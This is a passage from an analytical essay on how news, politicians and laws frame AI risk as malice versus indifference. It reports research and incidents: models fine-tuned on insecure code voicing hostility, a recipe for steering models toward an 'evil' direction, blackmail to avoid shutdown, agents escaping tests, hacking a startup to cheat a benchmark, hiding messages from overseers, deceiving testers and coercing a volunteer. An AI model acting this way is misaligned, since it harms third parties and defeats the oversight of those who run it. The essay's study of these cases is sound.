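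Other outlets handled the same announcement better. Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026) keeps "evil" in quotation marks, and the word "act" allows that the models may have been playing a role. The Next Web (2026) put it most accurately: "Claude did what the stories said it would do." If Anthropic is right about the cause, news stories about evil AI could add to the problem, since later models may train on them.

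### Emergent misalignment

The best evidence for something like malice comes from an experiment in which nobody threatened the model. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models on about 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw without mentioning it. They then asked the models about other subjects, such as what they would do as ruler of the world.

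The fine-tuned version of GPT-4o gave harmful or hostile answers to eight selected questions about 20% of the time, and to a broader set about 6% of the time. The original model gave almost none. Some answers said that AI should enslave humans and others gave advice that could have killed the user, much as a malicious AI in a novel might.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) summarizes two comparisons by Betley and colleagues. Models fine-tuned on secure code did not become hostile, and neither did models fine-tuned on insecure code that the user had requested for a class. The flaws themselves therefore can't explain the effect. The models that became hostile were trained on examples in which the assistant seemed to be harming an unsuspecting user. They apparently learned to write like the sort of assistant who would do that, and this affected their answers on other subjects.

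#### Features that researchers call "toxic" and "evil"

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI later looked for the cause inside the models. For *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), they compared a model's internal activity before and after harmful fine-tuning, using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks this activity into patterns called features. Each feature tends to respond to a particular kind of content. The feature most closely tied to the hostile answers was also strongly active on quotations from morally dubious characters in ordinary text, and the researchers named it the "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening it made a normal model give hostile answers, and weakening it improved the fine-tuned one. Further training on a few hundred harmless examples also restored good behaviour.

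Chen and colleagues (2025), in Anthropic's *Persona Vectors*, worked in the other direction, starting with a written description of an "evil" trait that included causing people to suffer out of hatred. They then followed these steps with two small open models.

1. They used one set of instructions to make a model display the trait and another set to make it avoid the trait.
2. They averaged the model's internal activity over each group of answers.
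3. They subtracted one average from the other to get a direction, v:

v = average activity in evil answers − average activity in the other answers.

4. They added a multiple of v to the model's activity while it was writing, which made its answers more evil.

Anthropic's researchers also found that the further a round of fine-tuning moved a model along v, the more evil its answers became. They had looked for evil from the start, whereas OpenAI's researchers named their feature after finding it, so the name "evil" is weaker evidence in Anthropic's case. The effect of adding v is real regardless of the name.

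#### Hostility without a lasting goal

These results fit malice better than the blackmail does. Recommending that people be enslaved doesn't keep a model running, get it resources or help it finish a task, so the hostility isn't instrumental. It isn't indifference either, since an indifferent system would have no reason to bring up human suffering in response to an unrelated question.

The results also count against MIRI's expectation that developers will find no dedicated "badness" circuits to watch, because current models do have internal patterns that researchers can monitor for hostility. But a system that was indifferent to people could be dangerous with very little activity in those patterns, so a monitor for evil could miss it, just as a test for hostility could.

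It is much less clear that the fine-tuned models have a malicious goal in the sense of step 1, a persistent push towards some outcome. GPT-4o still gave acceptable answers about four times in five. Most questions called for a single reply, which can't show whether a model would keep trying to hurt people when something got in its way, or give up anything else to do so. A few hundred harmless examples can also remove the behaviour, which suggests that any such goal is weak. The full title of *Re-Emergent Misalignment* attributes the effect to narrow fine-tuning that "erodes safety alignment". On that view, the training removed a restraint and exposed what the model had already absorbed from human writing, which contains plenty of malice.

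Quanta Magazine wrote in an August 2025 headline that an AI fed sloppy code "turned into something evil". Quanta used the word more fairly than GB News did, because the researchers had recorded hostile answers and some of them use "evil" as a technical label. The headline exaggerates mainly by suggesting that the change was complete and permanent.

The experiment is also a clear case of step 2. Betley and colleagues trained the models to write bad code, and the models also produced opinions about enslaving humanity that appeared nowhere in the training examples.

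### Agents that left their test environments

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed within about a week of each other that models being tested had escaped and got into real computer systems without permission. Huamani (2026) reports in an Associated Press story, *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development*, that both companies paused some evaluations while they added monitoring and other safeguards.

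The motive in OpenAI's case was mundane. *The AI did exactly what it was told, and that's the problem* (Kervin, 2026) reports that the models hacked a startup to cheat on a benchmark, a standard test of what models can do. This resembles the indifference argument on a small scale. The models pursued a score, their makers hadn't intended them to do so this way, the startup's interests didn't count, and access to its systems was useful. Only step 5 is missing, since the companies could still pause the tests.

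The models broke in deliberately to get the score, and any trouble this caused the startup was a side effect. Kervin's headline captures the resemblance to Russell's genie, which gives people exactly what they ask for, but it slightly overstates the case because nobody had asked for a break-in. The line below the headline, that nobody had told the models not to do it, is more accurate.

Other reporters used more dramatic language. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue OpenAI models behind 'unprecedented cybersecurity incident' teamed up to break out* also reports that the agents had left each other messages for months without anyone noticing. Agents can cooperate on a task without sharing a grievance, but this account makes them sound like prisoners conspiring. The headline of Huo's (2026) NPR story, *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?*, is at least about the reason.

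In August, the UK AI Security Institute reported that its own tests had found agents from the two companies taking unauthorized actions, including trying to trick a person into running malicious code. The institute reported this although its researchers had criticized loose evidence of scheming a year earlier. Three headlines show how differently the same findings could be interpreted.

- Stanciuc (2026), in *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab*, made the agents sound like naughty children.
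- Moon (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic models went on a hacking spree*, suggested abandon, or even enjoyment.
- Stokel-Walker, in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*, had a headline on the page saying that agents "went 'rogue' again", above a line about "a growing problem of control".

Under the coding scheme proposed earlier, all three would get "none" for motive. "Rogue" is the most ambiguous of these words. It can simply mean that something has escaped control, as the line under Stokel-Walker's headline suggests, but it can also mean a scoundrel. Deception doesn't establish malice either, because an indifferent system that expects people to interfere has a good reason to deceive them.

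Lynch and colleagues describe an incident outside the laboratory in which an autonomous agent published a personal attack on a volunteer who had rejected its contribution to a software project. They describe the attack as an attempt to coerce him into reversing his decision, which would make it instrumental harm, like the blackmail. It looks more like spite than the blackmail does, though, and most people would call a programmer who did this vindictive.

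### The coverage of Jacob Coxon's warning

These incidents were still recent when Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic on 8 September. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Huamani. Coxon wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence", and that future systems would "acquire real power and resources" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). In these statements he described what an AI would be able to do (step 5) and part of what it would seek (step 4), but gave no reason why it would kill anyone. The only motive he described was that of the companies, which he accused of caring more about beating their rivals than about safety.

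Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%. According to NDTV, he distinguished this fear from the summer's incidents, calling the risk from present models low and saying he worried about superintelligence that arises when AI systems improve themselves.

Most outlets repeated the forecast without adding a motive. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) refers to "out-of-control AI", which describes only a loss of control. Open's *‘AI could kill us all’* explains that Coxon meant a future generation of more autonomous systems, not today's chatbots. Stanciuc (2026) put the companies in the headline, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, and gambling is a fair metaphor for the argument because a gambler doesn't want to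 lose the stake.

The bigger problem was again omission. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, asked why this warning had spread so widely when similar ones had not. Another writer, in Fortune (2026), found that it had reached a group chat of reporters who don't cover technology, one of whom asked about "the impending AI apocalypse and what to do about it". The writer thought everyone should be asking this, and complained that Coxon had offered too little information and no "receipts". Readers who saw headlines about rogue agents in August and human extinction in September could easily connect them and imagine a rebellion, though Hubinger had kept the two separate.

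One commentator, Newport, did add ill will, but attributed it to people rather than AI. His *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* turned Hubinger's forecast into a threat by the company, though Hubinger was describing an outcome he feared. Still, Newport's reading has some basis in how people judge harm. A company that expects a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone and carries on is in roughly the position of Knobe's chairman, whom most people judged to have done harm intentionally. Unlike the chairman, Anthropic's staff say they care a great deal, which may make readers more forgiving or angrier.

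### Which motive fits which case

As in the worked example, the way to tell indifference from malice is to ask what the system gained by doing harm.

| Case | What the harmful act achieved | Closest fit |
|---|---|---|
| Blackmail tests | It might prevent a shutdown or replacement | Instrumental harm, possibly in a role learned from fiction |
| Hostile answers after fine-tuning on insecure code | Nothing further | Neither indifference nor instrumental harm; something like malice, without evidence of a lasting goal |
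| OpenAI models' break-in at a startup | A better benchmark score | Indifference to the startup, with the break-in as a means |
| Agent's attack on a software volunteer | Pressure to reverse a decision | Instrumental harm, on Lynch and colleagues' reading |
| Coxon's and Hubinger's warnings | A forecast, with no act to explain | No motive stated |

Only the fine-tuned models give the malice framing real support, and they show only that training can make a model express hatred it learned from people. GB News instead used "evil" for the blackmail tests, in which the model reasoned about avoiding a shutdown and Claude Opus 4 preferred to plead for its survival when it could.

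## How politicians and laws describe the risk

Jacob Coxon's warning reached Congress within two days. BNN Bloomberg's *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026), a Reuters report of 10 September, reported that lawmakers were calling for new rules because an Anthropic researcher feared that AI would escape human control. Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, quoted a House Democrat who wanted to "act with urgency". Politicians who demand action seldom explain why an AI would kill anyone. In the speeches and hearings below, they rarely describe a hateful machine and more often talk about jobs, criminals or China. Laws and official definitions mostly describe what an out-of-control AI would do, but not why.

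### Jobs, rivals and criminals

In May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, testified to a Senate subcommittee chaired by Richard Blumenthal. Blumenthal quoted a 2015 blog post in which Altman called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. "You may have had in mind the effect on jobs," Blumenthal then said, adding that jobs were his own biggest nightmare. Altman answered about jobs and didn't correct him.

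The sentence names a danger but not its cause, so Blumenthal supplied a cause that senators deal with all the time. Altman had given his own explanation a few lines later in the post. He wrote that a superintelligence needn't be evil to kill everyone, and that it would more probably not care much about people either way and wipe them out while pursuing some other goal that used their resources. That is nearly the whole indifference argument, and none of it came up in the exchange.

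Two months later, in *Written Testimony* to the same subcommittee, Stuart Russell (2023) asked how people could "maintain power, forever, over entities that will eventually become more powerful than us". His question accurately describes the problem in step 5 but doesn't specify what the entities want, so a listener could still picture a rival that wants the power for itself.

Politicians have an ordinary reason to prefer talking about jobs. *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) reports a poll of about 2,300 people taken after Coxon's resignation. In it, 80% expected extensive job losses within five to ten years, compared with 64% who thought it likely that advanced AI would eventually threaten humanity's survival. The pollster, Blue Rose Research, is aligned with the Democrats, and a think tank has accused it of asking leading questions about AI.

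Politicians also commonly change the subject to China. In June 2025 a House committee on the Chinese Communist Party held a hearing on advanced AI. According to the official transcript (U.S. Congress, 2025), its chairman, John Moolenaar, began by asking whether "free nations" or "authoritarian regimes" would lead the technology, and called the contest the space race of this century. *Congress Asks Better Questions*, by the blogger Zvi, recounts that the committee's senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi, played a clip from *The Matrix* and warned of a "rogue AI army". The machines in that film harm people instrumentally, by keeping them as a source of energy, but viewers are more likely to remember the software agent who calls humanity a disease.

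Krishnamoorthi's proposal at the same hearing was much closer to the experts' argument than his film clip was. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* quotes him announcing a bill that would require artificial general intelligence to be "aligned with human values", whether it was American or Chinese. Another member, Nathaniel Moran, explained step 2 well. He said that a programmer writes each rule in older software, but in modern AI "the system itself effectively writes the rules". Jill Tokuda told a witness, Mark Beall, that his testimony presented superintelligence as one of the largest existential threats, and then asked about authoritarian states. Members of Congress had evidently heard much of the argument by then, but the discussion kept returning to China because of the committee's purpose.

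Two House hearings on 14 January 2026 left even less room for it. At one, on winning an "AI arms race" against the Chinese Communist Party, Brian Mast said that AI helps to improve other AI, so "the further you get ahead, the further you get ahead" (House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast Delivers Opening Remarks* (2026)). Mast gave this feedback as a reason to hurry, but people who fear a loss of control worry about it because each round of improvement could leave human supervisors further behind.

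The other hearing was about the Trump administration's AI plan. Lima-Strong (2026), in *Transcript*, reproduces the opening statements of four members. Jay Obernolte spoke of cyberattacks and of personal data falling into the hands of "malicious actors", Brian Babin of Chinese espionage, and Haley Stevens of manufacturing and budget cuts. Zoe Lofgren brought up chatbots that had encouraged troubled users to kill themselves or others, and sexual images made by the chatbot Grok. None of the four mentioned loss of control.

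When politicians describe AI killing large numbers of people, they often have misuse in mind. Tech Policy Press' *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security* records opening remarks about a "bad actor" who uses a model to build a biological weapon, and about a foreign adversary who copies an American model, strips out its safeguards and releases it. The malice in these stories is human, and a security committee can reasonably worry about them. But a listener who has heard only these stories will conclude that AI is safe in the right hands, which contradicts step 2.

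At a hearing in the spring of 2026, Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, was blunter, asking the witnesses whether, in racing ahead with AI, "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction", according to Newsday. Like the reviewers who wrote of suicide and self-destruction, Crane blamed the builders and didn't say how the destruction would happen. Beall, again a witness, warned that the country could lose its competitive edge if Congress didn't act on national security.

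### Ambition and Frankenstein

Brad Sherman, a California Democrat who spoke about superintelligence as early as 2007, has tried harder than most to bring the argument into Congress. At a hearing in January 2026, he held up *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, recommended it, and said that AI companies weren't focused on the issue it raises. He added that the title told the whole story, but colleagues who relied on the title would have learned only the outcome and none of the five steps.

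On his office's web page about his bill, *The AI Research and Threat Assessment Act*, Rep. Brad Sherman separates AI as a tool in human hands from AI as a "creature" with its own objectives, and says that the bill is about the creature. This distinguishes misuse from misalignment more clearly than most politicians do. He also mentions models "plotting to murder in furtherance of a single goal", which makes the murder a means to an end, and says that meeting a new level of intelligence went badly for the Neanderthals.

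Sherman's page also lists human traits that the argument doesn't need. The bill would fund research into detecting and preventing "self-awareness, ambition, self-preservation, self-replication". Self-preservation belongs to step 4, but a chess program can defend its queen without self-awareness or ambition. An inspector looking for ambition could approve a machine that had simply learned the wrong goal, much as a test for hostility would miss an indifferent one. The list's last item, an AI "establishing its own goals and objectives", is broader and would cover some of these cases. The page includes "ambition" even though Sherman consulted Soares, one of the argument's main proponents, on the bill.

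Vice President J. D. Vance used a more sinister image in September 2026, after Coxon resigned and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown. Times of Oman's *Don’t build 'Frankenstein' and then ask for government regulation* (2026) quotes him on the *All-In Podcast* mocking AI developers who say they have built Frankenstein and want a "one-world governance structure" to deal with it. "If you're building Frankenstein, stop," he said. In Mary Shelley's novel, Frankenstein is the maker, and his creature starts killing because he and then other people have rejected it. Taken literally, the comparison implies that AI would be resentful.

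Vance didn't take it that far. He used the monster to argue that companies should be held responsible for what they build, and he wanted Anthropic to give other firms tools to defend themselves against its newest models' hacking abilities. Those tools would help against human hackers, and perhaps against an AI that hacked for its own purposes, but he spoke only of companies that want protection now. His advice to stop is close to what MIRI wants, but MIRI thinks everyone has to stop together, which would take the kind of international agreement that Vance was ridiculing.

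Vance was also somewhat suspicious of the companies' motives. In a clip that the journalist Rupar (2026) posted on 14 September, he said that AI firms begging for regulation felt like "a bit of a trojan horse", although on *All-In* he called Amodei's belief sincere and "not about regulatory capture". Earlier that month, Axios' *Vance sees some "spiritual dark energy" around AI* (2026) reported that when a Christian podcaster asked him about the end times, he said he saw "really, really weird spiritual dark energy" around some AI practices. No other politician quoted here comes as close to calling AI evil, but Vance was uneasy about how people use and personify AI and was not predicting what a superintelligence would do.

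President Trump, House Speaker Mike Johnson and the Department of War dismissed the September warnings, according to Franzen. Franzen, a technology journalist and a Democrat, agreed with Trump on this point, partly because he thinks an AI able to threaten humanity would be intelligent enough to value it. Under Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, an AI could be that intelligent without valuing humanity. Franzen was more afraid of people using AI to hurt each other, so his article, too, ends up focusing on misuse.

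### MI5 and the British prime minister

The head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, has been clearer about motive than any other official. In his annual speech in October 2025, *MI5 Security Threat Update 2025*, McCallum (2025) said that the service was starting to think about autonomous AI systems "which may evade human oversight and control". He said that he was not forecasting "Hollywood movie scenarios". "Artificial intelligence may never 'mean' us harm," he continued, but it would be reckless to ignore its potential to cause harm. His warning doesn't depend on malice, though he doesn't explain why a system that means no harm would evade human control.

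Later accounts of the message were less precise. LBC's *MI5 looking at potential risk from out-of-control AI* opened with "rogue" AI systems, a word McCallum hadn't used in the speech. Three months later in the House of Lords, Lord Fairfax of Cameron asked the government about the warning. His question, republished on the parliamentary records website Parallel Parliament (2026), quoted the phrase about evading control but not the one about meaning harm. Fairfax called superintelligence the most pressing issue facing humanity and thanked the campaign group ControlAI for helping to prepare his speech.

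On 30 November 2026 Andy Burnham, the prime minister, told a committee of senior MPs that humans must always retain control over AI systems. He warned of a tipping point at which AI could improve itself in ways that people can't fully understand or guarantee they could control (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). His warning covers step 2 and suggests how a system might reach step 5. He wants other countries to agree on four guardrails. The first defines alignment in plain language, as AI doing what people want, and adds a safety margin, that people should be able to notice when it goes wrong and intervene.

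The fourth guardrail includes keeping AI away from "bad actors", and Burnham spoke of a recent attack on the pensions ministry that he thought AI tools had enabled. He warned about both misuse and loss of control in the same appearance, but he didn't confuse them. Britain's AI Security Institute supported him on step 2. *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports the institute's view that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that nobody has reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems. Neither Burnham's office nor the institute, in its quoted remarks, explains what an uncontrolled AI would be trying to do.

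| Speaker | Date | Steps kept | Motive given to the AI | What else the speaker turned to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blumenthal | May 2023 | 5, in Altman's words | None | Jobs |
| Krishnamoorthi | June 2025 | 2 and 5, briefly | None stated; the film clip suggests hostility | China |
| McCallum | October 2025 | Part of 5 | Perhaps none | Terrorists and hostile states |
| Sherman, on his bill | Undated | 1, 5 and part of 4 | Ambition | Companies' reluctance to pay for research |
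| Vance | September 2026 | At most 2 | None stated; the monster suggests resentment | World government and hacking |
| Burnham | November 2026 | 2 and part of 5 | None | Misuse |

All of these speakers leave out step 3, the claim that an AI's goals would give people no weight. That step distinguishes indifference from malice. These few prominent statements from two countries can't show how often politicians make each change. They do suggest that counting words such as "Terminator" or "rogue" in parliamentary records would miss most of the distortion, because a speech about Chinese espionage contains neither word.

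### Official definitions of loss of control

Legislators have to be more exact when they write a law. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of the most powerful models. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model does one of a few listed things, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon or "evading the control of its frontier developer or user". Developers must report any loss of control that causes death or injury. They must also report a model that deceives them to evade their monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

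None of this requires anyone to establish what the model wanted, with one partial exception. The list also includes conduct without meaningful human oversight that would amount to murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it. California defines murder as unlawful killing with "malice aforethought", so on a literal reading malice still matters. But courts there also find malice, without any hatred, when someone knowingly endangers life and acts with conscious disregard for it. Lawyers have long called this malice, while the indifference argument would call it indifference. An AI that foresaw people's deaths and went ahead because they didn't count in its plans would fit the courts' description rather well.

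The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, includes loss of control among four risks that makers of the most advanced models should always assess. Loss of control here means that people can no longer "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Unlike SB 53, the code also lists possible sources of this risk, including misalignment with human intent or values, deception, resistance to having its goals changed, and power-seeking. This preserves step 2 and some of step 4, but the code doesn't explain why a model would seek power, so a reader could take "power-seeking" for a craving.

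The International AI Safety Report, written by an international panel of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. Its first edition, in January 2025, distinguished active loss of control, in which an AI undermines human oversight, from passive loss, in which people stop exercising oversight, perhaps because the system has become too complex or they trust it too much. Passive loss doesn't require the AI to resist anyone. Because the report is a scientific review rather than a set of rules, it can also discuss how training might produce the wrong goals.

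American bills from 2026 describe the risk in different ways. Sherman's starts from the AI's objectives. One that Senator Bernie Sanders announced in September would ban AI that surpasses human cognition, along with any program capable of overthrowing governments or subverting shutdown commands, according to Common Dreams. Sanders's bill is aimed at step 5, since the ban depends on what a program could do, whatever its motives. It would therefore also cover a superintelligence that cared deeply about people. Sanders used step 2 to justify the bill, saying that AI companies' leaders admit they don't fully understand the technology.

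### What a law gains and loses by leaving out motive

Criminal courts infer a defendant's state of mind from evidence about the person, but regulators have no comparable method for a neural network. Researchers still disagree about why Claude blackmailed a fictional executive, even though they have the full transcripts and can rerun the test. A rule that applied only to malicious AI would let a developer argue for years about whether its model meant harm. It is much easier to establish whether the model evaded control, and the danger to people near it is the same whatever its motive.

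The wording also lets people with different beliefs agree on a rule. A legislator who pictures Skynet, one who accepts the indifference argument and one who expects only software faults could all vote for SB 53. The law puts duties on the developer, a company that regulators can question and fine, so it doesn't need to treat the model as a wrongdoer.

Someone who reads only SB 53 will learn that a model might evade its developer's control, but not that almost any goal could give it a reason to. Without steps 3 and 4, the clause looks like a precaution against a freak accident or a film plot, and critics can easily describe it that way. The omission also affects how well the rules work. A duty to report incidents is most useful against systems that misbehave while they are still weak. If MIRI is right, a capable system with bad goals would behave well until it could prevail, and the first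 reportable incident might come too late. SB 53 partly allows for this. It requires large developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks before anything has gone wrong, and its clause on deception applies even if no one has been injured.

### What people lose when they lose control

Many politicians now use "control" as their main word for discussing AI risk. The Australian minister Charlton told a safety forum in Sydney that the defining question is "whether humans remain in control of what AI does". In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) complain that even people who write about loss of control at length rarely establish what control is. They list definitions based on failed oversight, on AI that operates outside human control and on AI that actively undermines it. Several of these use the word "control" to define loss of control. Some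 writers object that people never had control of AI and so cannot lose it.

Their own definition starts from people instead of machines. To be in control is to be able to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. They give four conditions:

1. People can set goals and change them later.
2. They have a working loop of sensing what is happening, deciding what to do and intervening.
3. They have enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way.
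4. The parts of the system they rely on have goals that are sufficiently aligned with theirs.

Two invented cases show how far Chin and colleagues' definition departs from the legal ones. Suppose a city lets an AI run its water supply, and after ten years nobody remembers how to work the pumps by hand. The city can switch the AI off at any time, so under the EU code it has not lost control of the model. But switching it off would leave everyone without water, so on Chin and colleagues' definition the city has lost much of its control over something it cares about. Now suppose an AI agent copies itself to a rented server, where it does nothing except add a small rental charge. Its developer has lost control of it, but people can still get what they want almost as well as before.

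The first case requires neither superintelligence nor resistance from the AI. Chin and colleagues conclude that people can lose control without an AI gaining it, and that this has been happening to various degrees for a long time. Their definition is useful for studying gradual dependence on technology, but it may be too broad for a statute because it would cover many ordinary failures. A regulator needs to know when a company has to file a report, and an engineer can at least check whether an AI is "evading the control of its developer".

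Their best criticism, which applies to politicians as well as researchers, is that writers often blur losing control over an AI system with people losing the ability to shape the world, and imply that the first leads to the second without explaining how. Steps 3 and 4 of the indifference argument describe one way this could happen. A speech that goes directly from "we could lose control" to "everyone could die" skips that explanation, so its listeners have to guess what the AI would have against them.

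## Analogies and denials: what each keeps and what it loses

Speakers who don't explain why losing control of AI would kill people often offer a comparison instead. Seven comparisons recur, and each makes some of the five steps vivid, but listeners also draw conclusions from the parts that don't fit AI.

| Analogy | Source | Steps it carries | Steps it omits | Wrong inference it invites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
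| Ants in the way of a dam | Hawking; Future of Life Institute | 1, 3, 5 | 2, 4 | AI would kill people only by accident |
| King Midas | Greek myth, applied to AI by Russell | Part of 2, a hint of 3 | 1, 4, 5 | A better instruction would solve the problem |
| Paperclip maximizer | Bostrom; Yudkowsky | 1, 3, 4, 5 | 2, in most retellings | Only a stupid machine would be dangerous |
| Gorilla problem | Russell | 5 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | Cleverer beings naturally want to dominate |
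| Coffee-fetching robot | Russell | 1, 4, a hint of 3 | 2, 5 | The machine is afraid to die |
| Human evolution | MIRI | 2, part of 3 | 4, 5 | Things turned out well last time |
| Chess program | Yudkowsky and Soares | 1, 5 | 2, most of 4 | The AI's aim is to beat people |

Many outlets printed Hawking's ant analogy without his remarks on survival and resources. The ants can do nothing to stop the dam, so its builder has no reason to kill them on purpose. People, however, could interfere with an AI's project. The Future of Life Institute's *Benefits & Risks of Artificial Intelligence* adds a one-sentence example that covers both side-effect and instrumental harm. In it, a superintelligence with a large geoengineering project might wreck the ecosystem as a side effect and treat human attempts to stop it as "a threat to be met".

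The gorilla problem, from Russell's 2019 book on controlling AI, compares us to gorillas, which now depend on what a cleverer species decides. *Human Compatible*, expanding.mind's outline of the book, summarizes the problem as losing control of our own future by creating a superior intelligence. The comparison shows how much capability matters, but it doesn't specify the cleverer species' goal, so listeners have to supply one. Those who think of hunting and conquest arrive at the urge to dominate that Pinker attacked, while those who think of nature reserves may feel reassured, much as Transformer's reviewer did about monkeys.

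The coffee robot, which Russell used in his debate with LeCun, is the best short illustration of step 4. Russell argues on a lecture slide that the robot can't fetch the coffee if it's dead, so it must disable its off-switch. The slide then adds a Taser. The word "dead" weakens the example because it makes staying switched on sound like a fear of dying rather than a means of fetching the coffee. The example also doesn't illustrate step 2, since the robot has exactly the goal its owner gave it, and a coffee robot couldn't plausibly defeat humanity.

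Evolution does illustrate step 2. Natural selection favoured reproduction, but it produced people who understand this and use contraception anyway, without any hostility towards evolution. The analogy leaves out any conflict over resources, and listeners may reply that humans turned out rather well. It also has no counterpart to the engineers who can inspect and retrain a model.

In *All of skluug's Comments + Replies*, skluug finds it natural to describe a chess program as having the goal of winning. The program feels no anger or hostility, but because one side's gain in chess is the other's loss, it pursues its opponent's defeat, as if w were −1 in the earlier worked example. An indifferent AI has no such aim. The programmers also wanted the program to win, so nothing has gone wrong with its goal.

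### King Midas and the better instruction

Midas asked that everything he touched turn to gold, and then couldn't eat. Writers applied this kind of story to machines long before Russell did. The LessWrong post *Norbert Wiener's Paper "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation"* quotes two examples from Wiener's 1960 article. In one, a sorcerer's apprentice enchants a broom to carry water and nearly drowns. In the other, a machine plays a war game whose rules don't match what the country wants, and wins "a nominal victory on points" while sacrificing the country's survival.

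These stories remove malice, since the god who grants Midas's wish does only what Midas asked. But their obvious moral is to word the wish better. On 5 December 2026, Live Science published *AI's 'King Midas' problem* (Walsh and Osborne, 2026), which presents an excerpt from the computer scientist Toby Walsh's book *God AI*. Live Science's introduction attributes the potential disaster to "a poorly thought out prompt". The University of Cambridge's *Living with artificial intelligence* likewise uses Midas to show why people will need to specify a powerful AI's goals "with great care". The physicist Sean Carroll draws the same lesson in his Preposterous Universe podcast episode *Stuart Russell on Making Artificial Intelligence Compatible with Humans*, where his introduction refers to constraints "we forgot to mention".

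Better wording would have helped Midas only a little, because if he had exempted food, drink and his family, he would still have turned his medicine and bed to gold. In an essay for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, Russell argues that people will find it increasingly hard to use AI built around fixed objectives, because they can't specify those objectives completely and correctly.

Even a complete list wouldn't fix step 2, because training has already shaped what a system pursues by the time anyone prompts it. *The Genie in the Bottle*, an introduction to alignment on LessWrong, distinguishes between people giving an AI a wrong or badly formulated goal and the AI developing its own. Midas illustrates only the first problem, but a capable system might understand exactly what its makers meant and still pursue something else. In Anthropic's blackmail tests, explicit instructions not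 to exploit personal affairs made blackmail less common but didn't stop it.

The myth's ending also misleads, because the golden touch doesn't resist being removed. Midas begs for relief, and the god lets him wash the gift away in a river. In *Human Compatible*, a Future of Life Institute podcast interview, Russell says that people can reset a stupid machine and correct its objective. But if a machine more intelligent than they are had the wrong objective, the result would be "a kind of a chess match" that they would lose.

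As a remedy, Russell proposes in his slides a robot that aims to satisfy human preferences, is uncertain what they are, and treats people's behaviour as evidence about them. Such a robot has a reason to let someone switch it off, because the attempt suggests that it was about to do something unwelcome. This resolves the coffee robot example, but the makers would still have to get that goal into a trained network, which is the problem of inner alignment.

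### The paperclip maximizer

Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, described a superintelligence whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, and which would resist any attempt to change that goal. Well-meaning programmers might create it by making "a big mistake in designing its goal system". It would turn the Earth, and later parts of space, into paperclip factories. This version contains all five steps, and the machine's motive is clearly not hatred.

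People who retell the story tend to leave out the programmers, and therefore step 2. In *Frankenstein's paperclips*, a press article reposted by Innovation Toronto, the AI "decides to amass as many paperclips as possible". Arun, a computer scientist, describes the motive very well in *Let's make paperclips!*, writing that the AI "need not hate humanity or consciously seek power". But Arun has someone give the AI the paperclip objective, which makes the story about Midas again. Bostrom himself encouraged this reading by warning people to be careful what they wish for from a superintelligence.

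Yudkowsky has said that he meant something else. LessWrong's *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")* credits him with the first mention of the idea on a mailing list. It says that in his version the makers gave the AI some other goal, but its internal processes settled on one that looks arbitrary to people. The entry now calls the AI a "squiggle maximizer", after tiny molecular shapes that resemble paperclips. Nobody would order a universe full of squiggles, so the new name prevents readers from thinking that the makers asked for what they got. In the evolution analogy, the squiggles correspond to junk food.

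The story still sounds absurd under its new name. *Frankenstein's paperclips* calls the scenario "apparently silly" before making its serious point, and Pinker called such a machine "artificially stupid". LessWrong's entry anticipates his objection, granting that the behaviour looks like "super-stupidity" by human standards because it sacrifices life, love and variety. But the machine has no reason to change its goal, because that would lead to fewer paperclips. This is a sound reply to people who think intelligence corrects goals, but it doesn't address those who think no competent company would build such a machine, and who may stop listening when they hear "paperclips".

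An explainer could choose a more sensible goal. Examples on LessWrong include eliminating cancer, which an AI could achieve by vaporizing everyone, and increasing the number of smiles, which could end with a galaxy tiled with tiny smiling faces. These goals don't make the machine look stupid, as an absurd goal does, but they sound like things people would request, so they suggest a badly worded order. The case of the OpenAI models that broke into a startup to improve a benchmark score avoids most of this difficulty, though it still lacks step 5. Improving a benchmark score isn't an absurd goal, nobody would want it done through a break-in, and the break-in really happened.

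### Denying that the danger is evil robots

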